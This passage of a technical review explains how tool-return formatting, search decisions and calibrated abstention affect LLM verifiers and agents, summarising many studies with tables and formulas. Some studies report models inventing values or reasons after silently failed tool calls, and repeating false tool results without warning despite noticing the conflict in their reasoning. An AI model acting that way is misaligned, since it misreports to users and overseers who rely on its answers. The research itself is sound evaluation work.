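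Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, come closer to isolating the facts. They gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name. They then varied what the search returned. A careful agent would ask which reservation the user meant. The table shows how often agents acted without asking. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

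| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| First match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| First match, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| First match, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| First match and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Seeing the total, even with no instruction attached, always led the newest models to open the second reservation before deciding what to do. Many earlier agents acted despite the total unless the search listed both records.

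The note worked almost as well on the newest models, but it also stopped them when only one reservation existed, because it appeared in both cases. In a verifier, the same caution would produce needless verdicts of "not enough evidence". An exact total avoids this because the model can use it to distinguish complete results from partial ones. Cancelling a reservation is a different task from judging a claim, but both require the model to check whether its relevant information is complete.

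### Tool descriptions

A model also receives a description of each tool before it makes any calls, and developers often state the tool's limits only there. The second row of the table suggests that this is much less effective than printing the limit with the result. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports the same problem on a benchmark of office tasks. Its search tools returned at most five results, as their descriptions stated, but leading models still occasionally mistook five calendar events for the full list.

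The cap had also distorted the benchmark's scores. Some tasks required the agent to assign work to the person with the fewest tasks, which was impossible because the cap kept the agent from listing all the tasks. Every model failed those tasks until Styles and Miller raised the cap on that search to 200.

A tool's description affects whether a model picks it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Of these, 3,093 did not describe what their tools return, and 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for an input. When several servers offered equivalent tools, models picked the one with a good description 72 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A verifier with two search tools may therefore choose the worse one if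 it has the better description.

### Failures that look like results

A tool's output can mislead even when the formatter prints everything it receives. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The query term "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned none and raised no error. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the server ignored the limit but reported success, returning 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit.

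The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that led to such failures. The models noticed the problem in 12 per cent of cases, told the user that nothing existed in 41 per cent and invented a figure in another 12 per cent. Wrong terms appeared in all 88 attempts before the accepted terms were listed in the tool's machine-readable input rules, and in none of 89 attempts afterwards. Several of the researchers work for the company whose service handled the calls, but the fix applies to any provider.

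Search engines that rank passages have the opposite fault, because they return their best matches even when none is relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the articles that answered certain questions from a Wikipedia index and tested several ways of reporting the failed search. The table gives the average share of questions on which Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer, which was the right response.

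| What the search returned | Declined to answer |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| The same passages after a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A statement that it found nothing reliable and the index may lack the answer | 83.7% |
| The same statement, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

Removing the irrelevant passages made most of the difference. The explanation added about 4 percentage points and the advice another 9, which supports the suspicion that instructions contributed to Jeffries's results.

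These messages had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. After the plain statement, they declined to answer only about 3 per cent of the questions and instead answered from memory, often correctly. Even a correct answer from memory is a problem in a verifier if the verdict is supposed to rest on evidence from the document. The answer was also already known to be missing when the software sent these messages. A real tool has to infer this, and the simplest detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tried with Qwen3-8B flagged only 16 to 37 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

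A tool can also report success while returning something unusable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions, such as what an account's balance was, and made every tool call fail. When the tool's output was marked as an error, the model always reported the failure. When the output was marked "ok" but contained "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, the model misled the user 45 per cent of the time, either by presenting a value or by inventing a reason for withholding one. It did so 23 per cent of the time for garbled values and 19 per cent for outdated or expired ones. This is an older model, and a model from the same family graded its answers, so the exact rates matter less than the contrast between marked and unmarked failures.

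### When the verifier numbers the evidence differently

A formatter can also cause a verifier to misidentify the passage a citation refers to. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) describes a system in which one model answers questions with citations such as "Text Evidence 4" and a second model checks them. The verifier's software rebuilds the numbered list of passages, and it must filter and cap the list exactly as the answering model's software did, with at most five passages per search query and ten in total.

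Suppose the verifier's software drops passage 3 because it looks like a duplicate. Passage 4 then becomes passage 3, and "Text Evidence 4" now points to the old passage 5. The verifier finds no support there, flags a correct citation as fabricated and triggers an unnecessary search. A wrong citation could also pass if the shifted number pointed to a passage that supports the claim. Rao and colleagues call matching numbers a critical requirement, but they did not measure how often mismatches occur or how many verdicts they change. The simplest protection is to save the list given to the answering model and give the verifier the same one. Permanent identifiers, such as a file name and page number, would also keep a citation pointing to the same passage when the list changes.

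### A checklist for tool returns

Formatter defects are fairly easy to find. Jeffries gave the coding agents Codex and Claude Code a short prompt asking them to compare the text each formatter prints with what the code does. The agents found both defects still live in the archive system and twelve further instances. Jeffries already knew about the two live defects when writing the prompt, so the twelve new findings are stronger evidence that the method works. The prompt also turned up defects in the popular open-source agent systems OpenClaw and Hermes, and OpenClaw's maintainers merged a fix. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* similarly advises developers to test their tools by running agents on them. A review of this kind can check the following points.

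- **Coverage.** Print what the tool searched and what it skipped, such as "searched the text of all 214 pages; charts not searched". In the archive study, the rewording that added the search limit removed most of the forbidden claims. The return should also list the filters used. Software can test a filter by repeating the query without it, as Li and colleagues did.

- **Totals.** Print both the number of results shown and the number found. In the reservation test, a total was enough to stop the newest models from acting on a partial result. If the total is unknown, the return should state that too.

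- **Truncation.** Mark every place where the formatter cuts text. Hermes cut matching lines at 500 characters without any sign, so a model could miss a qualification at the end of a sentence. Printing everything is not a good alternative. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, found that accuracy generally fell as structured tool returns grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, by 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 91 per cent for Mistral Large. For questions that required filtering or adding up records, all 15 models they tested did better when they wrote a short program than when they read the data directly.

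- **Uncertainty.** Label each estimate, including any value calculated from another estimate. In the archive study, the complete wording marked "page 8 of 14" as an estimate but gave the matching archive page, 149, without its own label. Some agents then presented page 149 as certain.

- **Source.** Name the document and the numbering system behind each identifier, and have software reject the wrong kind. Labels may not be enough when two records look alike. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a customer-service test. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A lookup that also required a matching street kept task completion close to its level with only one such customer.

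- **Date.** Print the date of the data and mark expired values as failures, since Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes misled users when such values arrived marked "ok". A list of amendments needs a date and a statement of its coverage as well, since an incomplete one can hide that a document has been replaced.

- **Error messages.** Mark a failed call as failed and suggest a next step that the verifier can actually take. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models that could only call tools. After a login expired, the models recovered in 82 per cent of runs when the message gave only the cause. When it also told them to run a terminal command, which they could not do, recovery fell to 45 per cent, even though a login tool was available. GPT-6 Astra fell from 75 to 6 per cent. For calls rejected because of a rate limit,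 "Wait before retrying" led to recovery in 6 per cent of runs, and naming the call to repeat raised this to 88 per cent. A useful message for a verifier might therefore be "page 131 did not load; open page 131 again".

- **Incomplete searches.** State outright when a search was incomplete, and carry that statement through to the verdict. Models differ greatly in whether they do this unprompted. In *MExAS*, OpenAI's Codex agents rarely acknowledged that their searches might be incomplete, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 72 of 100 runs. A required field can help. When Sethi and colleagues made the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, misleading answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. A verifier could fill in a similar line for search coverage before giving its verdict. Where the tool's code already records how much it searched, software can copy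 that figure into the final report without relying on the verifier to mention it.

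## Deciding when the verifier should look things up and when it should abstain

Even a well-worded tool return helps only if the verifier calls the tool. Each call uses tokens and time and adds new material that the verifier could misread. For every claim, the verifier has to choose whether to judge from what it already has, look something up, or decline to give a verdict.

### Judges with and without tools

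The simplest way to measure how much tools help is to give one model the same judging task with and without them. *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) did this for short factual answers. Its judge writes a search query from the question alone, summarises the top three results and notes whether they support the answer. It uses those notes to write the next query, and after a fixed number of rounds it returns true or false.

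Without search, the judges accepted most answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, they accepted 70 to 86 per cent without search and 48 to 55 per cent with it. Three annotators, who had the reference answers, also graded the models' answers. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers, search raised its agreement with the annotators from 0.375 to 0.701 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test used 300 questions per dataset and models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models know more, so they would probably gain less from search.

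Results are less even across kinds of task. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) asked judges to pick the better of two answers. They added three tools: a fact-checker modelled on SAFE, a tool that runs code, and a similar tool for arithmetic. The system first checks whether any tool suits the answers. If none does, the ordinary judge decides alone.

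GPT-4o with a one-line prompt picked the more accurate of two long factual texts 63 per cent of the time without tools and 81 per cent with them. A more detailed prompt, which asks the judge to write its own answer first, raised accuracy without tools to 78 per cent, and tools then added only 2 points. It makes sense to try a better prompt before adding searches.

Running code made a larger difference. On difficult programming problems, judges without tools chose the correct program in 26 to 42 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance. This may be because GPT-4 had written the incorrect programs and the judges preferred its style. Code execution raised the accuracy of the judge with the detailed prompt from 38 to 72 per cent. On easy programming problems, the judges were already right more than 97 per cent of the time, and tools lowered their scores by up to 9 per cent. Results on mathematics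 were mixed. In 18 of 30 failures that Findeis and colleagues read, the judge was wrong both with and without tools, and in 9 it had chosen the wrong tool.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 recorded runs by agents that searched the web, changed files and databases, or edited office documents. A judge with tools could open the web pages and inspect the files as the agent left them. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini gained most on presentations (from 45 to 76), presumably because a list of clicks doesn't show what the finished slides look like. The choice of model mattered about as much as tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools.

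The average also doesn't show how the kinds of error change. On the search tasks from Mind2Web 2, DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 rose from 63 to 82 with tools and its false alarms fell from 49 to 17 per cent, but its false acceptances rose from 21 to 36 per cent. If the verifier's job is to stop wrong claims from getting through, the version with tools is arguably worse, despite its higher F1.

Some judges did worse with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 70 to 63 on file tasks. GPT-5-mini dropped from 61 to 51 on broad web searches when Shi and colleagues ran it in a different agent framework, although tools had raised its score by 5 points in the original one.

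Misread tool returns caused 40 to 67 per cent of the errors DeepSeek-V3.2 made without extended reasoning, depending on the type of task. Failing to make a necessary tool call caused at most 22 per cent on any type, and most of the rest came from bad reasoning about correctly read evidence. In one case of bad reasoning, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge found seven pairs and saw that one copy of each was still in its original location. It considered the strict reading of the task, but called the agent's looser reading "defensible" and passed the run.

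### ARM-Thinker and the need for training

Training can also teach a model when to use tools. In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check answers about images and documents. It has a crop-and-zoom tool, 19 tools that check a text against instructions such as a word limit, and two tools for fetching document pages.

The first page tool takes a query, compares its embedding with those of the page images and returns up to five pages side by side in one picture. The second returns a single page by its number. In one example, two answers gave different zip codes for mailing a complaint form. The untrained base model picked 89104, which belongs to a Las Vegas address. ARM-Thinker searched the document, found the mailing address in Carson City on page 5 and correctly chose 89706.

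The training started with recorded runs by stronger models, which ARM-Thinker learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning followed in two stages. In the first, the model earned a reward for the correct format and another for trying any tool, whether or not its verdict was right. In the second, the reward depended mainly on the verdict:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{try}} & \text{wrong verdict, at least one call} \\ r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{answer}} & \text{right verdict, no successful call} \\ r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{success}} & \text{right verdict, at least one successful call} \end{cases}$$

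Ding and colleagues describe the last bonus as a reward for calls that contribute to a correct verdict, but the formula adds it whenever at least one call ran and the verdict was right, whether or not the call helped. ToolSciVer's training, by contrast, reduces the reward for calls the model didn't need.

The two-stage design scored higher than two simpler ones, making about 1.12 tool calls per item. A model rewarded only for accuracy and format made about 0.7 calls and reached 77.5 per cent. A model given a fixed bonus for every tool use made about 1.15 calls and reached 78.5 per cent. The call rates of 1.12 and 1.15 are so close that they are weak evidence that the two-stage model learned to be selective.

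To test reward models that use tools, Ding and colleagues built ARMBench-VL, a benchmark with 550 items on small details in images, 460 on long documents and 489 on instructions. For the image and document items, another model wrote wrong answers to match the correct ones in style and length. The table shows results with tools on and off, for this benchmark and for three tests of finding small details in large images (V\* and two versions of HR-Bench).

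| Model | ARMBench-VL | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tools | 46.1 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 64.6 |
| Base model, with tools | 44.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| ARM-Thinker, no tools | 59.2 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 70.5 |
| ARM-Thinker, with tools | 64.6 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 73.7 |

Tools lowered the untrained model's scores on all four tests, including a 25-point drop on V\*, but raised its scores on all four after training. Most of the improvement did not depend on tools, though. On ARMBench-VL, the trained model with tools scored 18.5 points higher than the base model without them, and 13.1 of those points remained when the tools were off. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of crop-and-zoom training.

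Documents remained difficult for ARM-Thinker, which scored 52.4 on the document items, compared with 58.7 for GPT-4o and 41.1 for the base model. Guessing should score about 50, because every document item is a choice between two answers or between true and false. One reason for the low score may be that the training used far fewer document examples than image examples. Another may be resolution, because the page tools shrink each page to at most 1,120 pixels on its longer side, which makes 8-point type on an A4 page about 11 pixels high. Ding and colleagues compare tools on and off only for the whole benchmark, so the contribution of the page tools alone is unknown.

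### Which lookups are worth making

An average gain doesn't show which calls were useful. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguish a model's need for a tool from the tool's utility. The model needs help with an item if its score without the tool is too low. The utility of the call is the change in score:

$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{tool}}(x) - s_{\text{no tool}}(x)$$

An item can have high need but zero utility, for example if the search finds nothing relevant. If the model already does well without the tool, calling it can help only a little and may make the result worse.

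Seven models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, with web search, without it, and with the choice of when to search. The table shows four of the models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the brackets give the share of items for which the model searched. The last column uses the better of the results with and without search for each item, chosen after the fact.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
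|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither chose when to search. GPT-OSS-120B searched too rarely, but when it always searched, its results got worse on 48 of the 150 items it had handled well from memory (32 per cent) and improved on 154 of the other 350 (44 per cent).

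The hindsight column overstates how much better a model could do. Running a model twice and keeping the better result each time raises the average even if the tool has no effect. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which ran at a setting that makes its answers vary, so its nine-point gap is an upper limit on what it could gain from better decisions about when to use the tool.

A model's own report of whether it needs a tool is a poor guide. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activations of the open models, and it generally predicted need more accurately than the models' own reports. Predicting utility, or whether the tool would help, worked much less well because it also requires knowing what the tool will return. The models' task was to write descriptions, whereas a verifier tests a specific claim, so the rates may differ. A builder can run the same comparison on a few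 hundred labelled claims, with the tool off and then on, and count for each setting how many verdicts only that setting gets right.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

No document can settle some claims, such as a claim about who will win an election in 2075. A verifier should return "not enough evidence" for such a claim, but a search will still return pages, and these can lead the verifier to give a verdict instead.

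Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions concern the future, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and others leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Averaged over nine models, search raised correct answers to answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent. Correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. (The paper's headline figures of 24.0 and 12.8 per cent express the same changes relative to the starting values.)

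Much of the drop in correct abstentions comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 gained half a point. Search therefore did only modest harm to abstention in most of the models tested. It increased computation more consistently, doubling the amount used per correct response, as measured in a unit that combines tokens read, tokens written and searches made.

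When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its correct answers levelled off after about seven, while its correct abstentions kept falling. This is a reason to cap searches, but for long documents the cap should not be too low, because agents that stop early can miss a revised figure.

The retrieved pages strongly influenced whether the models abstained. Six models abstained 89 to 99 per cent of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16 to 20 per cent of the time when all of it seemed to support some answer. The two groups contained different questions, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. Pages stating that something is unknown are also rare, and made up only 13 to 22 per cent of the search results for unanswerable questions.

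Changing the prompt improved abstention more than changing the document collection. Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised correct abstentions from 50.2 to 63.4 per cent and lowered correct answers from 71.4 to 69.6 per cent. Adding ten artificial documents per question, each stating that the question had no answer, raised correct abstentions only to 53.8 per cent. These models were answering questions, and nobody has repeated the test with verifiers. The equivalent prompt for a verifier would include a few worked examples in which "not enough evidence" is the right verdict.

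### Judge, retrieve or abstain

"Not enough evidence" is a verdict about the evidence, and a verifier can be confident in it. A verifier abstains when it isn't confident enough in any verdict, and it passes the claim to a person. A prompt can encourage a verifier to abstain, but it can't guarantee that the remaining verdicts will meet a given error rate.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, propose a method that aims to do so. Their judge decides whether a short answer to a question is true or false. As it writes its verdict, it assigns a probability $p$ to "true", and the method turns this into an uncertainty score:

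$$U = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The score is highest, at 0.69, when $p$ is 0.5. It falls to 0.33 when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and to 0.06 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. The method then uses two thresholds, $t_1$ and $t_2$.

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory, with uncertainty $U_1$. If $U_1 \le t_1$, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise it searches the web for the question, and the judge reads the top three results and judges again, with uncertainty $U_2$. If $U_2 \le t_2$, the system accepts the second verdict.
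3. Otherwise it abstains.

To set the thresholds, the developer runs both steps on a calibration set of examples with known correct verdicts. For each pair of thresholds, software counts the verdicts the system would accept and the errors among them. It then chooses the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping an upper bound on the error rate below a chosen risk level.

### How many correct verdicts are enough

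The observed error rate alone would be too optimistic, because a small sample can be lucky. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, allows for this. Suppose the system accepts $m$ calibration verdicts and $w$ of them are wrong. The bound is the error rate $R$ at which $w$ or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{w} \binom{m}{i} R^i (1-R)^{m-i} = \delta$$

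Any higher error rate would make so few errors even less likely. With $\delta = 0.05$, the true error rate is at or below the bound with 95 per cent confidence. If there are no errors, only the first term remains:

$$(1-R)^m = \delta$$

To bound the error rate at 5 per cent, the developer needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

so 59 accepted verdicts without an error are enough. With 58, the bound is 5.03 per cent, just over the limit. A single error raises the requirement to 93 accepted verdicts, and two errors raise it to 124. Only accepted verdicts count, so a system that accepts one verdict in ten would need about 590 labelled examples to get 59.

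### Results at different risk levels

Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times. The main measure was coverage, the share of answers on which the system gives a verdict. The table shows the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-8B, at a risk level of 20 per cent. For the second column, the judge received the search-results prompt with no results in it. The last column shows coverage under a stricter correction for trying many pairs of thresholds (see "Where the guarantee fails" below).

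| Dataset | From memory only | Search prompt, no results | Full method | Full method, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 83% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | not tested | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 57% | 74% | 30% |
| PopQA | 3% | not tested | 100% | 100% |

On NQ-Open, a set of real Google search questions, coverage rose from 7 to 82 per cent, and 18 per cent of the accepted verdicts were wrong. The gain is less impressive because a judge that always searched would have been right on 79 per cent of these answers, so the system had to leave out only the more doubtful ones to meet the limit. Badshah and colleagues also did not test a judge that always searches and has a single threshold, so their results show that searching helps, but not how much the two-step arrangement adds beyond saving searches. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled 45 per cent of the answers without a search,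 but Qwen3-4B settled only 9 per cent.

On HotpotQA, the search prompt raised coverage from 5 to 57 per cent even without search results (second column), so about three quarters of the total gain came from the wording of the prompt. Badshah and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gain to the retrieved evidence, and state that no version without retrieval exceeded 7 per cent coverage. The prompt for judging from memory contains one worked example, in which the answer is correct, and the search prompt contains none. This example may have made the judge too ready to answer "true" when it judged from memory.

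An error rate of 20 per cent is too high for most uses of a verifier. At a 10 per cent limit, Qwen3-8B's coverage was 63 per cent on TriviaQA, 4 per cent on HotpotQA and 2 per cent on NQ-Open. At 5 per cent, it was 12 per cent on TriviaQA and zero on the other two. A better uncertainty score, from a small add-on trained to predict the judge's mistakes, raised coverage on HotpotQA at the 10 per cent limit from 4 to 44 per cent. Stronger judges would presumably do better too, but the method needs the probability of each verdict, which some providers don't make available.

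Searching raised the judge's uncertainty score for 14 per cent of the answers on PopQA and up to 29 per cent on HotpotQA, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted each other. This can be useful, because a judge that was confidently wrong from memory ought to become less certain when it reads contrary evidence. However, this system never searches after a confident first verdict. In one example, Qwen3-14B judged from memory that the flag of Chad is plain green and accepted "Chad" as the answer to a question about Libya's former flag.

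### When web results change

The developer calibrates the thresholds with one set of search results, but the web keeps changing. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later and compared the top three results. They measured overlap as the number of shared results divided by the number of distinct results across the two lists. If a page counted as shared only when it kept its position, the overlap was 0.30 for TriviaQA and 0.24 for HotpotQA, so most positions held a different page. Regardless of position, the overlap was 0.47 and 0.40, so roughly half of the original pages were still in the top three.

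The old thresholds still worked. At the 20 per cent limit on HotpotQA, the error rate stayed at 18 per cent and coverage fell from 74 to 72 per cent. On TriviaQA, errors fell slightly. This is reassuring for stable facts, which many pages repeat. But the test covered only one judge and no breaking news, and the error rate could change much faster for a verifier that checks recent events or company figures. Repeating the search on a few hundred calibration items every month or so would show whether it has changed.

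### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration examples. A change of task, judge or answering model breaks this assumption, and the developer has to calibrate again. Using the verifier as a reward in training also breaks it, because the answers keep changing. Coverage depends on the answering model too. Qwen3-8B's coverage on NQ-Open was 47 per cent instead of 82 when it judged answers from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B.

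The labels also have to be correct. In these experiments, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer matched the reference, so an "error" is a disagreement with that model. If it was wrong on 5 per cent of the answers, the true overall error rate could be up to 5 points higher or lower, and the error rate among accepted verdicts could be off by more.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted verdicts, not to "true" and "false" verdicts separately. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 verdicts, 900 "true" and 100 "false", and the only errors are 50 of the "false" verdicts. The overall error rate is 5 per cent, but half of the "false" verdicts are wrong. A developer who cares mainly about false acceptances (wrong "true" verdicts) should calibrate a separate limit for "true" verdicts.

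The most serious gap comes from the search for the best thresholds. The bound holds for one pair of thresholds chosen in advance. With 1,000 calibration examples, there can be up to a million pairs, and the method keeps the one with the highest coverage among those that pass. Some pairs will pass by luck, and the search favours them. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a correction that divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. For a million pairs, the number of error-free verdicts needed for a 5 per cent limit rises from 59 to

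$$\frac{\ln(0.05/10^6)}{\ln 0.95} \approx 328$$

With this correction, coverage on NQ-Open drops from 82 to 5 per cent. The correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts and so are far from independent. Even the uncorrected thresholds kept the average error rate within the limit in every test. But an average over 100 splits doesn't show how often a single calibration exceeded the limit, and a developer calibrates only once. The headline coverage therefore comes without the formal guarantee, and coverage with the guarantee is much lower on the harder datasets.

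Splitting the labelled examples would avoid most of this loss. The developer can use one part to choose a pair of thresholds, then compute the bound once on the other part. Because the pair is chosen without using the second part, the ordinary bound applies, and 59 accepted verdicts without an error are again enough. If the pair fails, the developer needs fresh examples before trying another, because repeated attempts on the same examples would bring the problem back.

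## When a tool's answer is false, incomplete or out of date

A tool can return false information even when it and its formatter work as designed and nobody has tampered with the source. For example, a website may give the wrong date, a register may omit an entry, or a medical guideline may stay online after its publisher has withdrawn it. The verifier then has to weigh the tool's output against its own memory and the other evidence, and in most tests models give the tool's output too much weight.

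### How often models repeat a false return

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, inserted errors into the outputs of three tools and counted how often 14 models repeated them.

- Web search: the models answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former chancellor when the question asked for Germany's current one. Software dropped any result that still contained the right answer.
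- A delegated reader: the models summarised documents with the help of a second model, which returned five sentences on each document but not the text itself. One headline claim in each summary was false. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described it as using convolution instead of attention.
- Code: the models worked out 300 arithmetic expressions by running short programs. Software multiplied or divided every number the programs printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

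The adoption rate is the share of cases with false content in a tool return where the final answer repeats that content. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool, defined here as at least two correct answers in three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
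| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Delegated reader | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. When given the altered search results, several answered Albert II.

Models differed a lot, and a model that resisted false results from one tool did not necessarily resist them from another. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 5 per cent of the false code results but 68 per cent of the false search results. Larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer in 49 to 59 per cent of cases, with override rates of 33 to 40 per cent. The study did not include newer models, which may resist better.

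In the search test, plausibility affected whether the models adopted a planted answer more than any other factor. Adoption fell to 12.6 per cent when the answer was of the wrong kind, such as "11" for the German chancellor. The models seem to have checked whether an answer was plausible much more often than whether it was correct.

The search test was harsher than most real searches because the software also altered every later search, so an agent that searched again found the same false answer. On the real web, another page would often contradict it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested agents on questions about small data tables, such as which shop had the highest revenue. Software altered one tool result, for instance by attaching the highest figure to the wrong shop, but the tables stayed correct and the agents could inspect them. Success on 118 tasks still fell from 99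 to 67 per cent, from 98 to 59 and from 92 to 66 in three agent frameworks running a GPT model.

The highest adoption rate came from a further test by Yang and colleagues, in which seven models answered 60 multiple-choice questions about long documents using only a report of eight to ten sentences from a delegated reader. When one decisive sentence was false, the models adopted the wrong answer 94.7 per cent of the time, and the override rate was 91.9 per cent. These figures overstate the problem, because the models could not check the report against the source and had little reason to doubt it. Without the report they got only 40.3 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A model that guesses at random gets at least two of three attempts right about 16 per cent of the time, so some of the "overridden" answers were probably lucky guesses. A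 verifier that sends a cheaper model to read the 214-page annual report therefore needs to get back quotations and locators along with the summary, just as it needs to keep locators when it condenses its own notes.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Only 4.2 per cent of the search and code answers that repeated a false tool result contained a warning, and most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B. Without that model, the share was 1.5 per cent.

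When a model gave the false result, its reasoning had often identified a problem. In the code test, the full reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of the runs in which they gave the false result, and contained the correct value in 73 and 64 per cent. The figures for the correct value are more informative, because complaints about rounding or formatting also counted as conflicts. Other providers release only summaries of the reasoning, and for two GPT models these mentioned a conflict in at most 15 per cent of such runs.

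If a verifier's reasoning is readable, a simple safeguard would be for software to scan it for a stated conflict and send the claim to a person if the verdict doesn't mention that conflict. Nobody seems to have tested how many bad verdicts this would catch, and it would do little for a model that exposes only summaries of its reasoning.

### False reassurance does more harm than false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked whether the effect of a false tool result depends on what it claims. Their models judged whether C and C++ functions were "vulnerable" or "safe", so the task is closer to verification than question answering is. Each function came in two versions, one with a known security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The models received the code along with notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it.

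Liu and Gao then gave the model two kinds of false notes. For a flawed function, a false assurance stated that the missing safety check was there and cited a line. In one case the cited line was just "return -1". For a repaired function, a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing or gave no protection. The model could refute either kind by reading the function. Liu and Gao always compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations.

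The model deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64 per cent when given false assurances. False alarms were intended to lower the share of repaired functions that it correctly cleared, but they raised it from 67 to 79 per cent. The alarms pointed to the right line, where the model found the check.

Liu and Gao found much the same pattern in seven more models, which they had not used when forming the hypothesis. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations in the study.

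Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable can't be pushed any further by an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

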